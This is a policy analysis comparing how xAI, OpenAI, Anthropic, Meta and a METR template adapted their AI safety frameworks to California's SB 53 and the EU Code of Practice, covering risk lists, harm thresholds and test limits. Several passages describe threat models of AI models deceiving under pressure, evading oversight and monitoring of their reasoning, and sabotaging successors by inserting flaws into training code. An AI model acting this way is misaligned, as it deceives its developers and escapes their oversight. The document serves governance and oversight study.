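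The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set out and justified in its framework. It has to include a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong, since testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or users may find ways around the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards, returns to the beginning of the process and assesses the model again with those safeguards in place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer must repeat this until every identified risk is acceptable.

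The developer continues to monitor a model after release and may have to repeat the whole process because of what it finds. The European Commission requires the full process before a model goes on the market. The developer must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it must also normally do so every six months. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as a stage of training or an increase in computing power.

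### How xAI rebuilt its framework in June 2026

xAI's June 2026 framework follows this sequence almost heading by heading. The Code's second to sixth commitments are called "Systemic risk identification", "Systemic risk analysis", "Systemic risk acceptance determination", "Safety mitigations" and "Security mitigations". xAI uses the last four titles unchanged and shortens the first to "Risk Identification". It numbers two of these sections 2.3, perhaps because it assembled the document in a hurry.

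xAI acknowledges the Code in two footnotes, so it does not hide where the structure comes from. In the main text, however, it writes that "Early analysis" established four primary risk domains. These are the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. A reader who skipped the footnote might take a regulatory requirement for xAI's own finding.

Individual sentences are also close to the Code. The table shows what xAI took over and what it changed along the way.

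| Step in the Code | Wording or content that xAI took over | What xAI changed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | "analysing relevant characteristics" of risks, then picking out those "stemming from the model" | A "taxonomy" replaces the Code's list; no mention of information from the AI Office |
| Gather background information | All eight of the Code's methods, in the same order | Most of the examples that explain the methods |
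| Test the model | All eight kinds of test, from "Q&A sets" to "proxy evaluations for classified materials" | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Work out how harm could arise | "state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on scenarios | Modelling of "relevant" risks, where the Code covers each identified risk |
| Estimate the risk | "the probability and severity of harm" | The form of the estimate, such as a score or a matrix |
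| Monitor after release | Four of the Code's eleven example methods | Seven methods; "Model Report update" became "model update" |

Some of the borrowing is visible in the spelling. xAI, an American company, writes "analysing" and "modelling" in passages that follow the Code, but "analyzing" and "behaviors" elsewhere. It also refers to the effects of models on "natural persons", a legal term for human beings that is common in EU law.

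The last change in the table affects the meaning. In a Model Report, a developer explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Under the European Commission's text, monitoring after release helps the developer decide whether that report needs an update. In xAI's version, it helps xAI decide whether "a model update is necessary". This was probably a slip, because xAI refers elsewhere to updating an "evaluation report". Read literally, though, xAI's wording replaces a duty to keep regulators informed with a decision about the product.

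The Code lists eight ways to gather information and eight kinds of test as examples from which a developer can choose. For instance, a developer may run a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, or it may rely on question sets. A framework is the natural place to record that choice, but xAI copied both lists in full and introduced the tests with "may include". A reader can't tell whether xAI runs all eight kinds of test or only the cheapest.

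The Code's examples of monitoring include "(anonymous) reporting channels" and "(serious) incident reporting forms". The brackets let each developer decide whether its channel is anonymous and whether its form is only for serious incidents. xAI kept the brackets in its own framework, which leaves both questions open for its users.

Some of the borrowed text still sets a high standard. In August and December, xAI named particular tests but did not promise that its testing would match the best available. In June it wrote that it "conducts state-of-the-art model evaluations", without a "may". SB 53's ban on materially false statements covers what a large developer says about implementing its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If xAI's testing were clearly behind that of its peers, the June sentence could cause it legal trouble that the older text would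 not have.

xAI's more important departure from the Code is how often it reassesses its models. It promises the full process "at least once a year", half as often as the Code normally requires for a company's most capable models. The Code also requires developers to repeat the full process if the case for a model's safety is undermined, and it gives examples of events that could do this, including a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. xAI lists similar triggers, but says only that it "may" run "smaller-scale model evaluations" when they occur.

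xAI does make its evaluations a precondition for public release, so a new model should not escape assessment. This is firmer than the December sentence on release reviews, which described what the reviews include but did not make release depend on them. A model already on the market is another matter. Under xAI's text, it could cause a serious incident and receive no new evaluation until the annual one, although the Code would probably require a full reassessment.

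xAI's public June text also omits several things that the Code requires in a signatory's framework. It doesn't list or justify trigger points, estimate when xAI's models will reach a higher risk tier, or state whether governments or other outside bodies influence xAI's decisions to release models. It mentions risk tiers without defining any, and December's numerical limits are gone.

xAI may have supplied these details privately to the AI Office, since the Code lets a signatory publish only a summary of its framework. Unlike OpenAI, however, xAI does not describe its public document as a summary. California gives developers less room, because they must generally describe and justify any redactions in the published version. xAI's June text contains no such note.

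### What happened to the California insertions

The June rewrite removed much of what xAI had added for SB 53 six months earlier, even though SB 53 was still in force. xAI cut its claim to comply with the law, the review for "oversight evasion", the risk owners' audits and the two triggers for updating the framework. It also cut the mention of the Frontier Model Forum, although SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates industry best practices. xAI kept the sentence on encryption almost word for word and expanded its sections on security and incidents.

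Some of the deleted sentences have partial replacements. In place of the audits, xAI now refers to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether it follows the framework. It also promises to review the framework "periodically". It adopted the Code's rule that a company proceeds with the "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable, which could cover use inside the company. But xAI no longer names a model's evasion of oversight as a risk to check before internal use, although the tenth subject in SB 53 specifically includes that risk. It also deleted its description of working with outside testers.

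The June document appears to cover the ten subjects in California's law less completely than the December one. Unless xAI has published another framework for California, its answers on third parties and internal use are now weak or missing. This doesn't prove a violation, since SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach and no court has decided how full that description must be. But xAI could have kept the December sentences in the new structure with almost no effort. It may have decided that the Code's broader process already covered them, or it may have dropped them by accident in the rewrite.

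### METR's example framework

METR also revised a document after SB 53 became law. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer. The version dated 13 August draws on the Code and on companies' existing policies. The version dated 18 November adds SB 53 as a source and includes a key that shows which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. Readers of xAI's framework have to infer this by comparing the texts.

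The clearest addition is a passage on standards, which METR traces to the same clause of SB 53 behind xAI's two sentences. METR explains how its imaginary developer uses most of the standards. The developer follows NIST guidance on misuse in its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It bases its security commitments on a report by the research organisation RAND, and uses a reporting standard called STREAM when it publishes test results. A regulator could compare each of these claims with what the developer does.

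METR also added a question from SB 53 to its criteria for selecting risks: whether a model's conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The November table of contents adds entries for reports on internal-use risks and a changelog. Where the August text covered a subject in SB 53, METR sometimes only added a footnote. For instance, it treated its existing risk tiers as an answer to the statute's clause on thresholds. xAI also left its August text on thresholds unchanged in December.

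METR also made changes that did not come from California. It added the Code's requirement to reassess the most capable models every six months, which the August version lacked, and created a second, higher tier for cyberattacks. For automating AI research, it raised one of the two alternative tests for reaching the tier from projects that take a human expert eight hours to projects that take forty. It also required stronger protection of the model's weights before development begins. A developer that adopted the new text might therefore reach this tier later, but would face stricter security requirements when it did.

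A small revision by METR shows the difference between restating a duty and describing how to meet it. In August, METR also reproduced the Code's eight ways of gathering background information with little added. In November, it added details, such as naming the AI Incident Database and other collections of records as sources for past incidents, and the research group Epoch AI and the prediction platform Metaculus as sources for forecasts. xAI's list, published seven months later, resembles METR's August version more than its November one.

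METR risks nothing by being specific, because its template is for a hypothetical developer that cannot be fined for failing to consult a database. METR also left blanks for information only a real company could supply, such as the reasons for its trigger points or when it is likely to reach the next risk tier. xAI's public text omits the same information without indicating that it is missing. In November, METR wrote that it did not believe its template was "state-of-the-art", the standard the Code sets for a framework.

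### Covering a subject without describing a method

Drafting from the legal text fills gaps in coverage. As of August 2025, xAI had published nothing about reviewing a model's risks before using it widely inside the company. By January 2026, it had published a sentence on the subject, which California could enforce if SB 53 covers xAI. Using the legal text as a checklist also makes it harder for a company to leave out an awkward topic.

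The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Most of xAI's December insertions cover only the "whether". The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state an intention "to create more transparency". Rephrasing a clause of the law as a company's description of itself does little for that aim, because the public learns hardly anything it couldn't have learned from the law.

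As written, Europe's rules leave less room for this approach. METR interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the developer will meet the commitments on assessing and reducing risk. A company could dispute that reading, because the Code asks for only a "high-level description". But signatories accept that the AI Office should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A framework that repeats the Code's words without a working process behind them would probably fall short under that interpretation. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting also urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply.

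Copied words can also lose their defined meaning. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. xAI's June framework uses the word repeatedly without defining it. The AI Office could apply the Code's definition, because xAI signed the safety chapter. A California court might instead give the word its ordinary meaning, which would leave xAI more discretion.

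In xAI's defence, it could reasonably keep its framework general and describe its methods in detail in its reports on individual models, which are easier to keep up to date. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The Code's Model Reports must be more detailed, with at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

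These reports can show what xAI did with a particular model, but they come too late to serve as commitments. If xAI reports that it ran two tests for loss of control, a reader can judge whether two were enough but can't compare that with a promised number, because the framework never gave one.

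## Which risks are covered and how large a harm counts

A developer's promises to test its models and hold back dangerous ones apply only to the harms that its framework covers. California's SB 53 covers only harms that reach a minimum size and come about in certain ways. The EU Code sets no minimum size, and it includes harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

### The two legal lists

Reaching SB 53's minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, does not by itself make a risk catastrophic. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

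- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a gang used a model to shut down a power grid and supervised it throughout, the attack probably wouldn't count, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only models acting without meaningful oversight. A model that committed a million separate frauds of $2,000 each would do $2 billion in damage, but each incident would be far below the minimum. The statute also excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere.

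The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the Code's four specified risks as CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes helping humans mount large-scale attacks, so the Code would cover a gang using AI to attack a power grid. Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting what people do or believe, across a large population or among a few people who make important decisions.

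The four risks are a minimum, and CSET notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale, so companies have to judge its size without a fixed number of deaths as a threshold. OpenAI's FGF and xAI's June 2026 framework both allow for further risks, but neither lists a fifth.

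In the FGF, OpenAI merges the two legal lists and uses "systemic" for risks under either regime. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's phrase about humans being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with SB 53's list of crimes. Where the two regimes differ, OpenAI usually adopts the broader coverage. For instance, its definition of cyber offence follows the Code and isn't limited to unsupervised models.

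The FGF is narrower than SB 53 on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It covers them "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including risk from a model evading oversight. SB 53's wording would cover the risk of an employee misusing an unreleased model to design a weapon, but the FGF's apparently would not.

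### How many deaths count as severe

The table compares the figures in the two sets of rules with those that xAI and OpenAI have used.

| Text | Size of harm | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The three kinds of incident above |
| The Code | No figure | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
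| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| xAI, December 2025 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | The Code's four risks |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI's own categories |
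| OpenAI's FGF, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage | The Code's four risks |

xAI's August figure resembled one in an early version of SB 53. In its analysis of that version, the California State Assembly gave the minimum as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. By September, lawmakers had cut it to 50, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. xAI counted only deaths, so its standard was harder to reach than even the early bill's, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

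When xAI adopted the final statutory definition in December, it widened its coverage by halving the number of victims required and counting serious injuries as well as deaths. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the December threshold, but it would have met the August one only if it also did $1 billion in damage.

The same edit narrowed xAI's coverage of cyberattacks. In August, xAI said it focused particularly on requests that risked catastrophic attacks, including cyberterrorism by humans. In December, it focused instead on requests that pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53's definition, which excludes cyberattacks carried out under meaningful human supervision. The change probably had little practical effect, because xAI kept a separate promise of "heightened safeguards" for requests linked to major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

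The lower figure does not change what xAI does, because xAI did not change the tests that decide whether it releases a model. In both versions, release depends on how often a model answers restricted questions about biology and chemistry and how often it lies under pressure, and xAI kept the same limits for both. A model that passed in August would therefore also pass in December. xAI's filters for biological and chemical weapons block particular topics without estimating casualties.

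The number would have mattered only if xAI had looked for attacks too small for its old tests to catch. It could have added restricted questions about weapons that might kill 60 people but not 110, or checked whether its existing questions already covered them. The December framework doesn't mention either step.

SB 53's definition applies to covered companies whether or not they copy it, so the December edit mainly brought xAI's framework into line with the law. In June, xAI removed the figure again. It now promises to evaluate whether new kinds of risk meet its "significance and severity thresholds", but it doesn't publish those thresholds, so outsiders can no longer tell how large a new risk would have to be before xAI added it.

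OpenAI's figures differ by far more. In its comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute describes severe harm under the Preparedness Framework as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FGF's figures are at least 40 times lower for deaths and at least 200 times lower for economic damage. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, so both definitions now apply.

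Again, the test changed much less than the harm figure. The FGF's second tier for CBRN risks is almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's High level for biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices. Neither depends on how many people the weapon could kill, so OpenAI's testers may already have been catching some threats well below the old figure. The new figure therefore gives them little extra to look for.

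The figure could have more influence when a company decides which risks to track. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tracks a category under the Preparedness Framework only if, among other criteria, it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. A risk that might plausibly kill hundreds of people, but not thousands, could fail that test but pass one with a minimum of 50 deaths. But the FGF's four categories are exactly those the Code specifies, so the lower figure doesn't seem to have added any categories.

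The FGF's figure also omits serious injuries, which SB 53 counts. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", which makes it only an example of severe harm, and the FGF elsewhere adopts the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But an employee who consulted only the figure could overlook an attack that injured many people and killed few.

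### From research category to covered risk

The FGF's longer list adds two areas that the Preparedness Framework had set aside for research. One was long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work towards a goal for long periods without help. The FGF covers loss of control, with three tiers based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. The tiers strengthen OpenAI's commitments because testers now have descriptions to judge a model against. OpenAI weakens this change somewhat by calling the tiers "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework already tracked.

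The other area was nuclear and radiological weapons. The FGF includes them in its CBRN category, but none of the three tiers mentions them. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that anyone building a nuclear weapon would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It promises to keep developing threat models, which describe how an attacker might use a model to cause harm, and to consult national security experts. This sensibly explains why the risk is hard to test, but OpenAI's position has changed little since the subject was a research category.

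xAI had given a similar explanation in August and December 2025. It had concluded that its models did not substantially increase nuclear or radiological risk, partly because governments control the materials. In June it deleted that conclusion and put nuclear and radiological threats under its general safeguards for CBRN weapons. The new text is broader, but readers lost xAI's only published judgement about the size of the risk.

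### The return of manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its original Preparedness Framework but dropped it in version 2, in April 2025, leaving biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic also considered persuasion but concluded in RSP 2.2, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. When the Code came out in July 2025, neither company's framework required separate tests and safeguards for manipulation.

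Within a year, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all added manipulation to a framework. All four are subject to the Code's safety chapter, Google DeepMind through its parent company. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so a company writing only for California could have left it out.

The Code requires signatories to fully assess the risk of manipulation and set measurable tiers for it, not just name it. Signatories may use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four that the Code specifies. Manipulation is one of those four, even though it is arguably the hardest of them to measure.

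Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of misuse risks in September 2025, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company organises these risks around capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels", and uses early-warning tests to flag when a model may reach one. The addition therefore gives Google DeepMind the specific task of testing for manipulative ability and comparing the results with a stated level.

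Anthropic added manipulation to its compliance framework, the FCF, but not to the RSP. When Anthropic announced the FCF in December 2025, its summary of the risks did not include manipulation. Version 1.1 added the early tiers for manipulation in March 2026, though version 1 may already have mentioned the risk without setting tiers. By July, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) listed manipulation among the risks that the FCF covers.

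OpenAI restored harmful manipulation to its framework in May 2026, but with much less commitment. The FGF has a section on it but no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, which implies that it doesn't yet do so for manipulation. It mentions only system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, and says these "may be" the best way to address the risk, but doesn't promise to use them.

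OpenAI argues that evaluating a model before release is a poor way to deal with many of these risks. The argument has some merit, because the damage from a propaganda campaign depends on how many accounts spread the material and how many people believe it, and a test of the model alone can't measure either very well. Through monitoring, OpenAI could identify who is running such a campaign and close their accounts.

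However, the argument works best for OpenAI's own definition of manipulation, which is narrower than the Code's. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code also covers a model that deceives or persuades a single powerful official, perhaps over many exchanges and without the official realising it. Monitoring could easily miss one such conversation among millions. A developer could test a model's ability to manipulate individuals before release by measuring how far it changes people's decisions over a long exchange.

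OpenAI's published section on manipulation does not meet the Code's requirement for tiers. The FGF is only a public summary for European purposes, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a more detailed confidential document. But it would be odd for OpenAI to define measurable tiers there while telling the public that its approach was still exploratory.

xAI added manipulation a month later. It describes the risk as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. It gives CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks a subsection each, with at least some account of its safeguards. Manipulation has no subsection, and xAI doesn't identify a test or a safeguard designed for it.

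Read literally, xAI's general promises commit it to more than OpenAI's section does. xAI says it analyses each identified risk, conducts "state-of-the-art" evaluations and applies acceptance criteria before it releases a model to the public. Manipulation is one of its identified risks, so xAI would break its framework if it released a model without testing for manipulation. OpenAI has not clearly promised to run such a test. xAI doesn't describe what the evaluation should involve, however, so it could still argue that a short set of questions was enough.

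xAI may not have intended so strong a promise. It writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", a phrase that appears word for word in OpenAI's FGF. OpenAI had published tiers for three of its four categories. xAI has published none, for manipulation or anything else. It seems to have taken the sentence from its competitor without the tiers that give it a meaning.

California might not be able to enforce any of these promises about manipulation. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, which suggests that every commitment in it is enforceable. But the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and election interference would rarely qualify as one. A company could argue that its section on manipulation was added for European readers and falls outside the California law. The same dispute could arise over cyberattacks that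 humans direct. The Attorney General could also try to use the ban on false statements about implementing a framework, but that ban depends on the same definition of a framework.

### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's two frameworks now cover different risks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain the changes in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

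| Risk | RSP 2.2, May 2025 | RSP 3.0, February 2026 | FCF, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered, split into novel and non-novel weapons | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed | Covered |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with no formal category | Removed | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Covered | Covered, with a new threshold | Covered |
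| Sabotage by an AI model | No category | Covered as "high-stakes sabotage" | Covered, with loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Considered and left out | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risk from the RSP two months after publishing the FCF, which already covered it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) listed nuclear risks among the FCF's subjects on the day the framework appeared. The change moved the risk from a voluntary policy to a document that California can enforce. Both SB 53 and the Code include nuclear weapons, so Anthropic would find it hard to drop them from the FCF.

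Anthropic may not have kept the same safeguards when it moved the category to the FCF. In RSP 3.0, it commits to maintaining at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters, access controls and security for the model's weights. Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF mention tiers and mitigations for nuclear risks, but they don't commit Anthropic to this package. If the FCF requires less, Anthropic still lists the risk but has weakened its commitment to address it.

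Cyber risk is a clearer case of strengthening. Williams and Freund note that RSP 2.2 listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", not as a formal category. Removing those references therefore took little firm commitment out of the voluntary policy. The public gained a stronger commitment in the compliance framework, the FCF, which has tiers for cyber offence.

The RSP, Anthropic's statement of best practice, contains no commitment on cyberattacks. The omission is still strange, because Anthropic plainly takes cyber risk seriously in practice. Its transparency page describes restrictions on using its models to find software vulnerabilities, with exceptions for approved security professionals. The page also describes Project Glasswing, through which launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to help secure important software.

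The split could also affect what Anthropic reports. Under RSP 3.0, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall level of risk and explain its decisions to proceed. Anthropic can include cyber and nuclear risks in these reports, but the RSP no longer sets thresholds for those risks. Readers may therefore have to look for assessments of them in the model-specific reports that SB 53 requires.

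Anthropic added high-stakes sabotage to its voluntary policy, the RSP, two months after it included AI sabotage in its compliance framework, the FCF. By contrast, it has tended to revise thresholds in the RSP first. Williams and Freund describe high-stakes sabotage as the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed. For example, a model that writes much of a company's training code might insert a flaw that gives the next model different goals.

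The new RSP category mainly requires disclosure. Once a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how the company monitors it. This is a real obligation, since outsiders could notice if the description never appeared, but it does not set a level of protection that the monitoring must achieve.

### Meta without the Code

According to the Future of Life Institute, version 1.1 of Meta's first framework concentrated on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, and did not prioritize nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control or manipulation. Of the companies compared here, Meta would therefore have needed to add the most to cover the Code's four risks. It is also the only one that hasn't accepted the Code's safety chapter.

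Meta also defined severe harm differently, by whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable rather than by a number of deaths. These conditions could exclude harms that SB 53 includes. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would exceed California's minimum, but Meta might regard the damage as repairable. The "net new" condition could also exclude an attack that criminals were already able to mount without the model, even if the model contributed materially to it.

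Version 1.1 of Meta's framework did not list models evading human control or helping with nuclear weapons among its priority risks, though SB 53 covers both. If the law applies to Meta, this omission mattered between January and April 2026, when version 1.1 was still its published framework. Meta could reply that SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to catastrophic risk but does not require a separate category for each kind of incident. A framework with no process for assessing loss of control would be difficult to defend on that basis, because the statute specifically requires developers to describe how they manage models that get round oversight.

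When Meta replaced its safety framework in April 2026, California law gave it a reason to add loss of control and nuclear and radiological weapons, but no equivalent reason to add manipulation. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk still applied to any model advanced enough to qualify. But because Meta had not signed the Code, it could argue that manipulation was not a systemic risk for its models. The Code's signatories gave up that argument when they accepted the four specified risks.

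## Capability thresholds and numerical limits

SB 53 and the Code both leave companies to decide how capable a model must be before a risk they have listed calls for stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires only that a company describe its thresholds, so a company could comply with a high one or a low one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to explain how their thresholds guide their decisions, but it doesn't state how high any tier should be.

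In METR's template, the August 2025 tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with access to the model and a suitable set of challenges could test whether the model has reached this tier. Few companies publish thresholds as easy to test, and some made theirs harder to test when they revised their frameworks.

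### xAI's two limits

In its August and December 2025 frameworks, xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. In June 2026, xAI removed both limits and the names of all its tests. The table lists the tests in the December framework.

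| Test | What it measures | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's own set of biology and chemistry questions | How often the model answers restricted questions | Below 1 in 20 |
| MASK | How often the model lies under pressure | Below 1 in 2 |
| Sycophancy test | Flattery and similar behaviour in ordinary conversation | None |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills, with questions from dozens of virologists | None |
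| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | None |
| BioLP-bench | Ability to find the one mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail | None |
| Cybench | Performance on 40 professional-level hacking challenges | None |

xAI based its limit for biology and chemistry on refusals. It wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed harmless ones with restricted ones. A model with expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens could pass by declining to share it. The limit was therefore an acceptance criterion (a test of whether the remaining risk is tolerable) and not a capability threshold. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because they could run the model without xAI's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

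A 5% answer rate is fairly strict for a single question but less so for a user who keeps trying. If each rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried fourteen times would more likely than not get an answer. Real attempts would not be independent, and a good filter might block every version of the question. xAI did not specify whether the limit also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

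MASK distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance because a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure. xAI included it because a tendency to deceive could make a model harder to control. The limit was very lax, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass.

xAI never set a number for cyberattacks. In December it cited outside assessments that placed its models below a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and relied on its basic refusal policy for that reason. By June it had deleted this judgement. xAI now writes that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it promises "strict benchmarking" of its models' cyber abilities. It has thus raised its estimate of the danger without publishing the level at which it would consider a model too dangerous.

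xAI replaced the two limits with general criteria. It will apply acceptance criteria to every identified risk, with a safety margin, but it doesn't publish them. The decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Much of this passage closely matches OpenAI's FGF. Both companies write that they will check test results against further evidence "such as human expert red-teaming". OpenAI's sentence goes on to mention expert consultations and third-party evaluations, and xAI's stops there.

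xAI weakened its wording on tests for weapons of mass destruction and firmed up its wording on tests for loss of control. For weapons of mass destruction, it previously said it used public benchmarks and now says it "may utilize" public and internal ones. For loss of control, it previously described tests it "may use" and now says it "utilizes a set of benchmarks", including simulated deployments in a controlled environment. A simulated deployment could reveal more about a model's conduct than MASK does, but xAI could now satisfy the loss-of-control wording with almost any set of tests.

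The public arguably lost little. A limit of one half is a poor standard for honesty, and it can reassure people who don't look up what it means. A company can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it more honest elsewhere. The old limits also would not have met the Code's requirement for tiers based on capabilities, because they measured behaviour and covered only two of the four specified risks. On paper, xAI's June promise to evaluate every identified risk with "state-of-the-art" methods is more demanding.

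On the other hand, even a lax numerical limit can be checked. Any researcher could run MASK on a released Grok model and compare the result with xAI's limit. A dishonesty rate of 60% would have been strong evidence that xAI had broken its own framework, without any debate over what "acceptable" meant. Under the June text, the researcher could criticise the result but could not show that xAI had exceeded a limit. Critics can also argue for a specific change to a published number, such as from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10.

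xAI's stricter limit, on biology, was harder to check because the questions were private, though California's Attorney General could presumably have obtained the results. Outsiders could run only the test with the lax limit. Even so, removing the numbers weakened the framework. xAI could have kept them as a minimum and added the Code's broader process. In both 2025 versions, it had planned to "add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks".

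### OpenAI's tiers and its older levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for each risk it tracks, High and Critical. The FGF has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Tier 1 mostly describes models below the High level. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 corresponds to High and Tier 3 to Critical, often word for word.

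| Levels compared | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | FGF, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: High and Tier 2 | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The same, but by giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Cyber: Critical and Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same |
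| Biology and chemistry: High and Tier 2 | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The same |
| Biology and chemistry: Critical and Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process of making a biological threat without human help | The same |
| AI self-improvement: High; loss of control: Tier 2 | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long tasks and can reliably evade detection |
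| AI self-improvement: Critical; loss of control: Tier 3 | Fully automates AI research | Is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The FGF's cyber tier refers to small organisations, which could narrow the tier. A model that helped only a large state hacking unit might be High under the Preparedness Framework but not reach OpenAI's Tier 2. This is unlikely to matter often, because a model that automates attacks from start to finish would probably help small groups too. OpenAI also adds examples to each tier, and those for Tier 2 include "technical novelty" and consistent operations that avoid discovery. If testers treated these examples as requirements, a model would have to be more capable to reach the tier.

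The larger change concerns AI research. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it speeds up OpenAI's researchers enough, whether or not it can deceive anyone. The FGF's Tier 2 describes both expert-level work and an ability to evade monitoring, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning. If Tier 2 requires both, a model that greatly speeds up research but can't evade monitoring could be High without reaching Tier 2. Such a model may be less likely to escape control, but it could still advance AI development faster than the company can test the results. The older definition captures that danger better.

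The Preparedness Framework also has a number for the Critical level. One sign that a model has reached this level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI has not abandoned the figure, but left it out of the FGF, its SB 53 framework.

The FGF is also unclear about which part of the loss-of-control tiers is firm. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the three tier descriptions mentions self-improvement. They refer to "complex projects" and software in general. An employee applying the firm part would need to check the Preparedness Framework to find out what it is.

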